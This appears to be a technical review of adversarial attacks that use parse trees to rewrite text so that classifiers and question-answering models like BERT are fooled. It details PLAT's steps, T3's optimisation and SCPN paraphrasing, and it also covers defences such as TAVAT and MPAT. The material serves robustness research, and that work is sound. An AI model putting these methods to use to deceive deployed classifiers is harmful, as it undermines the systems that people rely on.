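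Verbs restrict their subjects and objects in ways that agreement doesn't cover. In "The judges gathered at noon", the verb needs a plural subject, although "gathered" has the same form for singular and plural. "Insisted" can take the clause "that lunch was ready" but not "whether lunch was ready". The Penn Treebank labels both clauses SBAR, so a swap that relies on the label would allow "The judge insisted whether lunch was ready".

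Pronouns depend on words that may be far away. Replacing the subject of "The women praised themselves" with "the judge" leaves "themselves" without a matching noun phrase. The word a pronoun depends on can also be in another sentence. Replacing "Mary" with "The lunch" in "Mary sat down. She was hungry" leaves each sentence grammatical on its own, but "she" no longer refers to anyone, and a tree that covers one sentence at a time can't show this.

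Some labels also group phrases with very different uses. In the Penn Treebank, "last week" is a noun phrase in "The judge arrived last week", but replacing it with another noun phrase can produce an ungrammatical sentence, such as "The judge arrived the lunch". The treebank has an extra tag that marks "last week" as an expression of time, but parsers commonly leave such tags out.

Finally, the parser may get the tree wrong. In "The judge ate the lunch and the theory failed", the word "and" joins two clauses. If the parser takes "the lunch and the theory" for a single noun phrase, an attacker could replace that phrase with "it" and get "The judge ate it failed". Such mistakes are more common in text that differs from the parser's training data. In *Substructure Substitution*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2021) trained a parser on the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper articles, and tested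 it on other kinds of English. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the true phrases that it finds. The parser scored 82.3 out of 100 on posts from customer-support forums and 74.3 on transcribed conversations. If the two shares are about equal, roughly one in six of the parser's phrases was wrong in the forum posts and one in four in the conversations.

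### Swapping phrases in parsed text

Shi and colleagues created additional training data with SUB², a method that replaces a phrase in one training sentence with a same-label phrase from another. It keeps the result even if it is ungrammatical or doesn't make sense. They note that this amounts to estimating a grammar from the parsed sentences and drawing new sentences from it. The substitution proof applies to the estimated grammar, but that grammar also generates many strings that aren't English.

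The new sentences were useful anyway. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues trained parsers on only 50 sentences and compared several ways of adding more. The table gives F1 scores.

| Added training data | English forum posts | French forum posts | English conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 27.3 | 29.1 |
| Sentences with their words shuffled | 55.9 | 48.8 | 37.0 |
| Sentences with a word replaced by a BERT model | 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
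| SUB² | 71.8 | 70.8 | 64.6 |

SUB² gave the best results, but shuffling the words also helped a lot, even though it makes nearly every sentence ungrammatical. Shi and colleagues could not explain why. An improvement from training on added sentences is therefore poor evidence that those sentences are grammatical. Sentences used in an attack have to meet a higher standard than training data because a person may read them.

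They also tested how much the label helps in text classification. With about 800 sentences from film reviews, swapping any two phrases gave an accuracy of 39.7%, and requiring the same label raised it to 43.1%. Requiring that both phrases come from texts of the same class gave 45.0%, while requiring both the same class and the same label gave 44.1%. On news articles, the label made almost no difference. Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance, but the results suggest that the class of the text a phrase came from, which says something about its meaning, was at least as useful as its syntactic category.

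Dependency trees allow a similar swap, exchanging a word and everything that depends on it instead of a phrase. *TreeSwap* (Nagy, Lakatos and colleagues, 2023) applies this to training data for machine translation. It takes two sentences and their translations, and exchanges the subjects, or the objects, in both languages. Each sentence must have exactly one subject and one object, the head words of the exchanged parts must have the same part-of-speech tag, and each part must contain a noun or a name.

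Unlike the constituency label NP, the dependency labels distinguish subjects from objects. This helps in a language such as German, where "der Richter" ("the judge") becomes "den Richter" as an object. But none of the conditions explicitly requires the swapped phrases to match in number, so unless the tags distinguish singular from plural, a plural subject can end up with a singular verb.

Nagy and colleagues say that many of the resulting sentences are nonsense. Three annotators examined a sample of the generated English and German pairs and found that most were still correct translations of each other, which is what matters for this task. The added data improved translation in all four language pairs they tested. The better of the two kinds of swap raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. It brought no improvement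 on legal, medical or computing texts.

SUB² and TreeSwap take their new phrases from other sentences and ignore the words around the gap. TextFlint, the robustness toolkit by Gui and colleagues, uses both the category and the context. One of its transformations replaces part of a sentence using an infilling model and keeps only the suggestions that have the same syntactic category as the original words. For "history lesson" in "This is a good history lesson", the model might suggest "story", "data set" and "for you". TextFlint keeps the first two and rejects "for you", a prepositional phrase that would give "This is a good for you". Because the model uses the context, it should also avoid some errors that matching the category alone allows, such as a plural noun after "a". As with single words, the new phrase can differ in meaning from the old one, as "data set" does here.

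Other transformations in TextFlint replace names with others of the same type. Gui and colleagues had three native speakers rate samples of original and altered texts from 1 to 5. When the program replaced people's names in film reviews, the average grammar rating hardly changed, from 3.75 to 3.73. When it replaced film titles, the rating fell from 3.70 to 3.49. Gui and colleagues point out that the program's lists of names contain common phrases such as "go home". If the program treats these words as a title in "we had to go home", it may produce "we had to Titanic".

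## How does an attack use a parse tree to choose and rewrite phrases?

PLAT, the phrase-level attack that Lei and colleagues published in 2022, uses the parse tree only to find where a phrase begins and ends. It then removes the phrase and has a language model fill the gap. The new phrase doesn't need to have the same category as the old one, so the substitution proof doesn't apply, and whether the sentence stays grammatical depends largely on the language model.

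### Cutting out a phrase and filling the gap

PLAT attacks a text in five steps:

1. It parses the text and collects the phrases whose subtrees are no deeper than a set limit. A phrase's subtree is the part of the tree below its label.
2. It masks each phrase in turn, notes how far the victim model's probability for the correct class falls, and sorts the phrases by this drop.
3. It removes the first phrase on the list and samples 5,000 ways of filling the gap.
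4. It discards the fillings that suit another class better than the correct one.
5. It tries the remaining fillings on the victim model and keeps the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability. If the victim model's answer is now wrong, the attack stops. Otherwise it returns to step 3 with the next phrase, skipping any that overlap with a phrase it has already replaced. It gives up after 11 rounds.

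In "The quality of the food plummeted", step 1 can yield "the quality of the food", "the quality", "of the food", "the food" and the one-word verb phrase "plummeted". The whole sentence is not a candidate because PLAT's list of twelve labels excludes clause labels. Lei and colleagues set the depth limit to 4, and it applies only to the phrase's own subtree, so a short phrase qualifies no matter how deep in the sentence it is.

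Step 2 resembles TextFooler's ranking of words, but PLAT masks the phrase instead of deleting it. It replaces each token with its own mask, so the text keeps its length. In step 3, it replaces the whole phrase with a single mask, which the infilling model, BART, can fill with any number of tokens up to three more than the old phrase had. BART chooses each token from the 50 with the highest probability. It also regenerates the rest of the sentence, sometimes with changes, so PLAT keeps only the versions in which the other words are unchanged.

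The new phrase can be a different grammatical type from the one it replaces. One positive Yelp review begins "Excellent food at this out of the way place". PLAT replaced the noun phrase "Excellent food" with the clause "I had nothing but fun", which turned a fragment into a complete sentence. A category filter like TextFlint's would have rejected this change. It would probably also have rejected a worse one in a transcribed conversation about a car, where PLAT replaced "the oil" in "if I just keep the oil in" with "it that's all I got", which is not a noun phrase and does not fit.

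Because BART uses the words on both sides of the gap, PLAT may be less sensitive to parsing mistakes than an attack that swaps matching phrases. For example, a parser might wrongly label "the lunch and the theory" as one noun phrase in "The judge ate the lunch and the theory failed". An infilling model can still use the word "failed" and might write "the soup but the plan".

### A filter for the label

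A fluent replacement can still reverse a review's meaning, so PLAT needs a way to check that the original label still applies. TextFooler and CLARE rely on a semantic similarity filter. Lei and colleagues instead trained a RoBERTa model to predict hidden words in texts from each dataset, with a marker for the correct class in front of every text. The model's predictions then depend on the marker.

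Let the new phrase b consist of the tokens z₁, …, z_m. PLAT hides each of these tokens in turn and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives them:

L(b, y) = P(z₁ | all other tokens, y) × … × P(z_m | all other tokens, y).

It does the same with the markers of the other classes and computes the likelihood ratio

R(b, y) = L(b, y) / max L(b, y′),

where the maximum is over all classes y′ other than y. PLAT keeps the phrase if R is at least 1.

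Suppose that PLAT removes "watery" from the negative review "The soup was watery". With the negative marker, the model gives the two words of "rather thin" probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, so L is 0.001. With the positive marker, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, so L is 0.0002. The ratio is 5, so the phrase passes. For "really good", L might be 0.0012 with the negative marker and 0.012 with the positive one. The ratio is then 0.1, so PLAT discards the phrase.

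A threshold of 1 is lenient because it allows phrases that are equally likely in both classes. "Served hot" might be one such phrase, although "The soup was served hot" is no longer a complaint. A higher threshold would exclude these phrases, but Lei and colleagues found that raising it can lower the success rate and make the texts worse. In long reviews, the filter checks only the sentence that contains the new phrase.

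To test the filter, they trained new classifiers on PLAT's outputs, labelled with the original classes. If an attack often changes the correct label, many of these labels are wrong and the classifier should learn less. Classifiers trained only on adversarial texts were 88.8% accurate with the filter and 87.3% accurate without it. Adding the original texts to the training data raised these figures to 89.2% and 88.6%. The filter seems to help, but the gaps are small and the test is indirect. Human raters judged that PLAT kept the label more often than CLARE or MAYA did, though that comparison covers the whole attack, not just the filter.

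### MAYA and paraphrasing out of context

*Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Su and Wei, 2021) introduced MAYA, which also uses a constituency tree to divide the text. MAYA gives every constituent of more than one word, including the whole sentence, to three paraphrasing systems, one of which translates it into another language and back. It then replaces only that constituent in the original text with the paraphrase. It can also use a masked language model to replace single words.

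The paraphrasing system receives only the constituent, so it can return text that is correct by itself but doesn't fit the rest of the sentence. In an article about the swimmer Michael Phelps, MAYA changed "Michael Phelps won the gold medal in the 400 individual medley" to "Michael Phelps the gold medal in the 400 individual medley was won by him". The system had apparently received only the verb phrase and turned it into a complete passive sentence. PLAT avoids this problem because BART's input includes "Michael Phelps" before the gap.

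Chen and colleagues write that MAYA rejects a paraphrase if LanguageTool finds more errors in the new text than in the original, and that it selects the candidate whose embedding is most similar to the original's. Lei and colleagues nevertheless write that MAYA has no restrictions comparable to PLAT's. The two groups' measurements also conflict, although both used LanguageTool to count errors after attacking BERT with MAYA on AG News, a collection of news articles. Chen and colleagues found 15% fewer grammar errors, while Lei and colleagues, who ran the released code, found 4.3 additional errors per text. The released code may apply the grammar rule differently from the published description, but neither paper establishes whether it does.

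Chen and colleagues also measured how much changing phrases contributes to MAYA's success. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences averaging 21 words each, MAYA fooled BERT on 98.8% of the texts when it could change both words and phrases, and on 51.9% when it could change only phrases. The success rate was 12.9% when it changed only noun phrases, 15.8% with only verb phrases, and 43.6% with only adjectives.

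PLAT probably succeeds with phrases much more often than MAYA in part because it has more candidates to choose from, while MAYA has only a few paraphrases of each constituent. When Lei and colleagues reduced PLAT's samples from 5,000 per phrase to ten, its success rate on Yelp fell from 98.4% to 38.8%, but with 100 samples it was 92.2%. The texts also differ in length, and a Yelp review, at about 130 words, has many more phrases to attack.

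Generating many candidates can mean many queries and long running times. PLAT may have to query the victim model thousands of times for a single phrase, and it took about 160 minutes to produce 100 adversarial reviews on one graphics card. MAYA needed an average of 71 queries per successful attack on SST-2. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 18 by training a second model to imitate MAYA's choices, which could select a promising candidate without querying the victim model. The imitator still succeeded on 94.4% of the texts.

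### Results on four datasets

Lei and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. The table gives the results for Yelp reviews and AG News. The edit distance is the number of words one would have to change, insert or delete to turn the original text into the altered one, divided by the text's length. The last column is the average change in the number of errors that LanguageTool finds. The original texts had a perplexity of 51.5 on Yelp and 62.8 on AG News.

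| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Edit distance | Perplexity | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TextFooler | 94.5% | 0.11 | 101.1 | 0.73 |
| Yelp | CLARE | 97.3% | 0.07 | 65.2 | 0.08 |
| Yelp | MAYA | 97.0% | 0.43 | 78.9 | 5.23 |
| Yelp | PLAT | 98.4% | 0.17 | 56.8 | 0.33 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 65.5% | 0.29 | 339.0 | 1.43 |
| AG News | CLARE | 68.0% | 0.09 | 97.2 | −0.03 |
| AG News | MAYA | 94.2% | 0.64 | 168.6 | 4.30 |
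| AG News | PLAT | 95.7% | 0.34 | 80.3 | 0.58 |

PLAT had the highest success rate and the lowest perplexity on both datasets, but it changed more of the text than the word-level attacks. Its edit distance of 0.34 on AG News means it edited about 16 words in a 46-word article. CLARE changed far fewer words and added fewer errors, but it failed on about a third of the articles. The columns after the success rate cover only successful attacks, so those figures for TextFooler and CLARE on AG News leave out the texts that were hardest for them.

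The other two datasets contain sentence pairs. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Lei and colleagues attacked the longer sentence of each pair. They report that PLAT again had the best success rate and perplexity. The next table gives the results for the two word-level attacks.

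| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Edit distance | Perplexity | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | TextFooler | 58.6% | 0.15 | 159.0 | 0.67 |
| MNLI | CLARE | 86.2% | 0.10 | 82.7 | 0.09 |
| QNLI | TextFooler | 57.8% | 0.19 | 164.5 | 0.62 |
| QNLI | CLARE | 82.6% | 0.15 | 75.9 | 0.03 |

Noun phrases were PLAT's most common target on all four datasets, making up 39.9% of the phrases it attacked on Yelp and more than half on the other three.

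### How much the tree contributes

Lei and colleagues also exchanged individual parts of PLAT and repeated the attack on Yelp.

| Version of the attack | Edit distance | Perplexity | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAT | 0.17 | 56.8 | 0.33 |
| TextFooler's word replacement instead of phrases | 0.09 | 92.8 | 0.68 |
| All constituents instead of labelled phrases | 0.16 | 58.1 | 0.29 |
| T5 instead of BART | 0.16 | 61.4 | 0.41 |
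| GPT-2 instead of BART | 0.16 | 61.4 | 0.42 |

Replacing single words instead of phrases raised the perplexity from 56.8 to 92.8, but this version also dropped infilling, because TextFooler takes its candidates from word embeddings. CLARE, which uses infilling on single words and needs no tree, reached a perplexity of 65.2 on the same reviews. CLARE differs from PLAT in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that infilling accounts for most of the improvement.

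The choice of labels seems unimportant. When the attack targeted all constituents instead of only those with phrase labels, perplexity rose by 1.3, less than it did when the infilling model was changed, and LanguageTool found slightly fewer errors. This comparison does not test whether the boundaries matter, because both versions cut the text at constituent boundaries.

Testing whether the parse tree's phrase boundaries matter would require an attack that removes random spans, such as "of the" or "food has really", and keeps everything else the same, including the lengths of the gaps. An infilling model can fill these gaps too. Lei and colleagues report no such control in the paper or its appendices, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the tree.

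When Lei and colleagues raised the depth limit from 4 to 25, which lets PLAT replace much longer phrases, the added errors fell from 0.33 to 0.19 per review. They attribute this to fewer errors at the edges of the gaps. If they are right, a parser could help by placing those edges between phrases. But this evidence is weak because the count is a net change. Yelp reviewers make mistakes, and replacing longer stretches of a review also removes more of the reviewer's own errors, which could explain the drop.

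Lowering the depth limit to 2 reduced the success rate from 98.4% to 27.4%, apparently because the attack had too few phrases left to choose from. Lei and colleagues say the limit affects success only slightly, which is true for limits of 4 or more.

### An attack on a hardened model

Some training methods make a classifier harder to fool. In adversarial training, the developer disturbs the training inputs in the way that hurts the model most and teaches the model to give the correct answer anyway. For a model with parameters θ, the aim is

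min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(f(X + δ), y) ].

X stands for the embeddings of the input tokens, δ for a small shift in those embeddings, and ε for the largest shift allowed. The inner maximization finds the most harmful shift, and the outer minimization adjusts the model to withstand it. A shifted embedding usually doesn't match any real word, so the method needs no synonyms or parser.

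*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) refined this method by giving each token its own shift. Tokens that affect the loss more can shift further, and a table carries each word's shifts from one batch of training texts to the next. The main aim was higher accuracy, and the method raised BERT's average score on the language-understanding benchmark GLUE from 78.3 to 80.9. Against TextFooler attacks on film reviews, it raised accuracy only from 13.6% to 15.8%, but TextFooler had to replace 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1%.

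Lei and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on Yelp with TAVAT, which they describe as a defence against word-level attacks, and attacked it again.

| Attack | Success on ordinary BERT | Success on TAVAT model | Edit distance on ordinary BERT | Edit distance on TAVAT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.5% | 64.2% | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| CLARE | 97.3% | 92.5% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| MAYA | 97.0% | 98.6% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
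| PLAT | 98.4% | 99.2% | 0.17 | 0.28 |

TAVAT rarely stopped PLAT's attack but made it harder, since PLAT had to change roughly 36 words in an average review instead of 22. PLAT's success rate rose slightly, by about eight reviews in a thousand, but this is not evidence that TAVAT made the model weaker.

The difference between word-level and phrase-level attacks also doesn't fully explain the results. CLARE mostly changes single words and lost only 4.8 percentage points, while TextFooler lost 30.3. TextFooler can only use close synonyms, whose embeddings are near the original word's, but CLARE can use any word that fits the gap and passes its similarity filter. TAVAT may protect mainly against small changes in meaning, and PLAT may succeed because it has so many other fillings to try.

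*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) introduces *AdvFooler*, a defence that disrupts the attacker's search. It randomizes the numbers inside the victim model so that the model's confidence scores mislead the attacker. Both PLAT and MAYA use these scores to pick the most damaging version. In one example, MAYA's first paraphrase was clearly the most harmful to the unprotected model. The defence made the scores harder to tell apart, and MAYA chose the last paraphrase instead.

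### Training on paraphrased phrases

A developer can also use the tree to create training texts. *MPAT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) parses each training text and paraphrases its multi-word constituents one at a time, much as MAYA does. In one example, MPAT replaces "This movie" with "This film". It discards a new version if its perplexity is higher than the original's, because inserting a paraphrase can cause grammatical errors. In the remaining versions, it replaces about 35% of the words with WordNet synonyms. According to the pseudocode, the perplexity check comes before this step, so it can't catch errors that the synonyms introduce.

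During training, the model receives a randomly chosen version x′ in place of the original x, with the original label y. MPAT also shifts the embeddings slightly, as in ordinary adversarial training, and adds a term to the loss:

Loss(f(x′ + δ), y) + λ · ½ ‖a − a′‖².

Here a and a′ are the model's internal representations of x and x′ just before its final layer, and λ is the weight of the new term, set to 1 in the experiments. The term penalizes the model for representing the two versions differently. This is useful only if x and x′ mean the same thing, which MPAT does not check directly.

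Zhang and colleagues tested the method with three word-substitution attacks: TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS, an older attack that mainly uses synonyms. They used IMDB film reviews, AG News, and SNLI, which has sentence pairs like those in MNLI. The table shows the attack success rate against BERT before and after training with MPAT.

| Attack | IMDB | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 44.6% → 11.7% | 33.9% → 12.9% | 29.2% → 10.2% |
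| TextFooler | 56.3% → 6.8% | 37.7% → 4.8% | 44.6% → 13.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 87.4% → 24.5% | 75.2% → 20.3% | 74.0% → 25.4% |

BERT's accuracy on unaltered test texts rose by between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. However, the attacks may have been weaker than usual. TextFooler fooled the undefended BERT on only 56.3% of the IMDB reviews here, compared with 98.7% in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Some of the altered texts are poorly written. In one article about an earthquake, PWWS changed "the Richter scale" to "the Richter exfoliation". The model trained with MPAT still classified this article correctly, but that is not much evidence of how it would handle a fluent altered text.

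Most of the protection came from the synonyms. In an ablation that appears to use PWWS, paraphrases alone left the attack's success rate on IMDB at 40.3%, while synonyms alone reduced it to 18.6%. Adding paraphrases to the synonyms and embedding shifts raised BERT's accuracy under attack by about five points on all three datasets. The effect on the attack's success rate was less consistent. The rate fell from 18.2% to 17.0% on IMDB and from 11.9% to 10.2% on SNLI, but rose from 10.2% to 12.9% on AG News. The success rate against the full method on IMDB is 17.0% in the ablation but 11.7% in the main results, a gap larger than the improvement from the paraphrases.

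Zhang and colleagues point out that synonyms have an advantage in this comparison because the attacks replace words. Paraphrased constituents would be more relevant to an attack that rewrites phrases, such as PLAT or MAYA, but the experiments include neither.

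## How can a parse tree govern a whole rewritten sentence?

PLAT and MAYA mostly change a sentence one phrase at a time. Other attacks use a parse tree to control the whole rewritten sentence, in one of two ways. Some keep the original tree and change the words, so "The soup was cold when it arrived" might become "The bread was stale when it came". Others keep the meaning and impose a different tree, which might give "When it arrived, the soup was cold". Both kinds need a sentence and a tree to start from, but they test a model for different weaknesses and fail in different ways.

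### Keeping the tree while the words change

*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses a sentence's dependency tree to rewrite it. The attack leaves the original text unchanged and adds the rewritten sentence to it. One negative Yelp review contained the complaint "I kept expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around". T3 turned this into "I kept expecting to see chickens and chickens walking around" and put the new sentence at the start of the review. The victim model's rating changed from the most negative to the most positive.

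The attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, which makes this a targeted attack. It runs as follows:

1. A parser assigns a dependency tree to the sentence.
2. An encoder works up the tree to the root. It gives each word a vector of 300 numbers that combines the word with the vectors of the words that depend on it, so the root's vector represents the whole sentence.
3. The attack adds a small shift to one or more of these vectors.
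4. A decoder works down the same tree and writes one word at each node. Its choice depends on the word above, the decoder's internal state there, and the label of the link between them, such as "subject".
5. The attack adds the new sentence to the text, compares the victim model's scores with the desired answer, and adjusts the shift. It repeats steps 4 and 5 up to 100 times.

Wang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on 500,000 Yelp reviews to reproduce sentences, so without a shift the output should be close to the original. To find the shift d for a classifier, the attack minimizes

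‖d‖ + c · max(s_other − s_target, −κ).

Here s_target is the victim model's score for the desired wrong answer, and s_other is the highest score of any other answer. The constant c balances the two terms, and κ is the lead the attacker wants s_target to have over s_other. If s_target is 2.1 and s_other is 3.0, the second term is 0.9 · c. This term falls as s_target rises relative to s_other, and stops falling once s_target leads by κ. The attack follows the gradient of this expression, so it requires access to the victim model's internals. Picking a single word has no gradient, so the decoder produces weighted mixtures of words during the search and picks one word per node at the end.

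T3 has two versions, which differ in step 3. The leaf version shifts the vectors of the individual words. It turned "I had an emergency situation" into "I had an appalled situation", changing only one word. The root version shifts only the root's vector, which can affect every word because the decoder starts from there. It turned "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" into "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988". For a six-word sentence, the leaf version can adjust 1,800 numbers and the root version 300, which probably explains much of the difference in their success.

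The sentence about Donald Trump comes from an attack on question answering. The question was "Who ended the series in 1989?", and the correct answer was Jonathan Powell, a BBC controller. T3 turned the question into a statement with a false answer, rewrote it while keeping the name fixed, and added it to the end of the paragraph. To avoid contradicting the paragraph, the new sentence must not share any words with the sentence containing the correct answer. The victim model then answered "Donald Trump".

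The table compares the two versions when the attacker has full access to the victim model. SAM and BiDAF are older neural networks. The review figures are the share of reviews that received any wrong star rating. The question figures are the share of questions for which the model returned exactly the attacker's false answer.

| Task | Victim model | Leaf version | Root version |
|---|---|---|---|
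| Review ratings | BERT | 99.3% | 63.7% |
| Review ratings | SAM | 96.7% | 81.0% |
| Questions | BERT | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| Questions | BiDAF | 71.2% | 53.3% |

BERT gave 29.7% of the reviews a wrong rating without any attack, and the figures for reviews may include these errors. Even so, the leaf version made BERT give the exact target rating on 99.0% of the reviews. When Wang and colleagues generated the sentences against SAM and then tried them on BERT, the rate was 49.9%. TextFooler, which could change only the added sentence, reached 4.2%.

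Human readers also did worse on the altered texts when Wang and colleagues tested them on 100 texts for each task. Accuracy on the reviews fell from 95% to 82% with both the root and leaf versions. On the questions, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 91.0 to 81.8 with the root version and 82.9 with the leaf version. Wang and colleagues consider these drops small and attribute part of them to longer texts and randomly broken ties between readers. When they broke every tie in favour of the correct answer, the score of 82.9 rose to 89.2, but the same rule might also have raised the score on the original texts. The 13-point drop on the reviews suggests that some of the added sentences made the correct rating unclear, in which case the attack was not valid.

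Readers preferred the root version's sentences in 65.7% of the comparisons on reviews and 69.5% on questions. They compared the two versions only with each other, so these results don't show that either version's English is good. Both produced garbled sentences, such as "Donald Trump networks regain a rating leads on american on 1985" from the root version and "Teachers on their group group Donald Trump" from the leaf version. Keeping the dependency tree fixes the number of words and the links between them, but it doesn't ensure that verbs agree with their subjects or that prepositions are correct. The published formula for the decoder also doesn't include part-of-speech tags.

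Wang and colleagues also tried an ordinary encoder and decoder that process the words in sequence. This version of the attack reduced BiDAF's share of exactly correct answers only from 60.0% to 51.3%, while the root version reduced it to 29.3% and the leaf version to 15.0%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tree, because the sequential model was much worse at reproducing sentences.

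### Keeping the meaning while the tree changes

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) describes SCPN, a system that takes a sentence and a target parse tree and writes a paraphrase with that tree. Given the film-review sentence "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" and a tree template that begins with a prepositional phrase, SCPN wrote "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier labelled the original correctly but mislabelled the paraphrase.

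Training SCPN required pairs of sentences that mean the same but have different trees. Iyyer and colleagues used a collection of more than 50 million pairs, made by machine-translating the Czech half of a Czech–English corpus into English. Each translation was paired with the corpus's own English version of the same sentence. A parser assigned a tree to each sentence. During training, SCPN received one sentence and the other sentence's tree, and learned to produce the other sentence. Nobody had to label the changes in syntax by hand, because the parser's trees captured whatever changes the translation had introduced.

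A full target tree is awkward to choose because it specifies almost every word's category, so the user supplies only a template, the top two levels of the tree. For "She drove home." the template is a sentence made of a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. A separate network expands the template into a full tree, using the original sentence's tree as a guide, and SCPN writes the paraphrase from that full tree. Iyyer and colleagues had tried giving SCPN the template directly, but the paraphrases were often short and formulaic and lost the original meaning.

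The expanded trees matched their templates 99.9% of the time, but the finished paraphrases matched only 51.6% of the time. Using the correct full tree instead of an expanded one raised the rate to 64.5%. Iyyer and colleagues note that many misses differed from the template by a single constituent. Plain back-translation, which translates a sentence into Czech and back without a target tree, matched 11.1% of the time.

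Crowd workers rated 100 paraphrases from each system, each with a different template from its original sentence. They judged 62.3% of SCPN's outputs to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not paraphrases. The figures for back-translation were 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%. Imposing a tree therefore seems to have reduced quality only slightly, though a filter had already removed outputs too far from the original in wording or meaning.

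Iyyer and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a type of network that predates BERT, on two tasks, classifying sentiment in film reviews (SST) and deciding how two sentences are logically related (SICK). They drew ten templates at random from the twenty most common and counted a prediction as broken if at least one paraphrase changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Back-translation also had ten attempts. Crowd workers labelled 100 successful outputs for each method and task, and the validity column gives the share that kept the original label.

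| Task | Method | Predictions broken | Validity | Broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

Nearly a quarter of SCPN's successful outputs were invalid. Multiplying the share of broken predictions by the share of valid outputs gives a rough estimate of the genuine errors on SST, about 32% for SCPN and 14% for back-translation. Invalid texts therefore do not fully explain SCPN's advantage on this task.

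The last column shows the effect of adding each method's paraphrases to the training data. SCPN's paraphrases made the classifiers harder to fool and barely changed their accuracy on ordinary test texts (83.1% to 83.0% on SST, 82.1% to 82.7% on SICK). However, Iyyer and colleagues used the same templates for training and for the attack, so, as they point out, the experiment shows robustness only to those templates.

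### Two successors from 2021

SCPN uses the same list of templates for every sentence, and some of them don't fit. For the sentence "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes", one template gave "look at the time the thief comes".

AESOP (Sun, Ma and Peng, 2021) looks for suitable templates instead. It finds sentences in its training data whose parse trees resemble the input's, and samples from the templates of their paraphrases. It then writes the new sentences with BART, the pretrained model that PLAT uses for infilling. Sun and colleagues had annotators judge ten paraphrases for each of 50 sentences from two datasets. The table gives the share they judged valid.

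| System | Questions from Quora | ParaNMT sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SCPN | 33.0% | 17.4% |
| AESOP with SCPN's fixed templates | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| AESOP with templates chosen for each sentence | 65.0% | 70.6% |

On both datasets, replacing SCPN with AESOP's writing model improved results more than choosing the templates did. Part of the gain comes from following the template less strictly. Given "i had a dream yesterday and it was about you" and a template that starts with an adverb, SCPN wrote "maybe it was about you". AESOP wrote "you were in my dream last night", which keeps the meaning but doesn't start with an adverb.

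Sun and colleagues also collected AESOP paraphrases that fooled BERT and asked crowd workers to relabel them. On the film reviews in this collection, BERT's accuracy was 18.6%. Training on AESOP's paraphrases raised it to 48.5%, and training on SCPN's to 46.5%. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 58.4% with AESOP and to 49.6% with SCPN. The comparison favors AESOP because it generated the test sentences.

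BERT's accuracies before training suggest that many of the paraphrases were invalid because they changed the correct answer. The collection contained only paraphrases for which BERT's answer differed from the original label, so BERT's accuracy would have been zero if the workers had confirmed all the original labels. Assuming that the same BERT model produced both sets of answers, the workers agreed with BERT against the original label on about a fifth of the film reviews and nearly half of the RTE pairs.

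The other successor removes the need for paraphrase pairs, which are scarce in most languages. In *Syntactically-Informed Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Non-Parallel Data*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained SUP, a variational autoencoder. This kind of model represents a sentence's content as a region of possible vectors rather than a single one, which helps it generate varied text. SUP first learns to reconstruct a sentence from its content and the top three levels of its tree. Training then supplies a different tree and rewards the output if a parser recovers the new tree from it, and if SUP can turn it back into the original sentence.

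SUP's paraphrases were worse than SCPN's. On questions from Quora, annotators judged 35.0% of them to be grammatical paraphrases, compared with 55.0% for SCPN. SUP was nearly as effective as SCPN at attacking a sentiment classifier. It broke 28.0% of predictions with 68.0% validity, compared with 29.2% and 72.2% for SCPN. Retraining the classifier on the paraphrases reduced the share of predictions broken only to 25.0% for SUP, and to 21.3% for SCPN. Yang and colleagues suggest that SUP would be most useful in languages without paraphrase data, though these experiments were in English.

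### Which weaknesses the two approaches expose

If an attack keeps the tree and the meaning but changes the words, a wrong answer suggests that the model relies too much on particular words. T3 is a less direct test because it adds a sentence, and its success on questions depends heavily on where that sentence comes from. The leaf version reduced BERT's share of exactly correct answers from 81.2% to 29.3% when it started from a reworded question, but only to 67.9% when it started from a random sentence. BERT seems to pick answers near words that resemble the question, a weakness that has little to do with the tree.

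An attack that imposes a new tree is meant to find models that rely on a familiar word order. The sentence about watching a child suffer is a clear case because its paraphrase uses almost the same words as the original. Many other paraphrases also change the words. In one of SCPN's outputs, "an excellent burglar" became "a great thief". If a classifier fails on a sentence like that, either the new structure or the new words could be responsible. Iyyer and colleagues observe that back-translation mostly substitutes words and keeps the structure, yet it still broke about a fifth of the predictions. A cleaner experiment would compare reordering the same words with substituting words in the same order.

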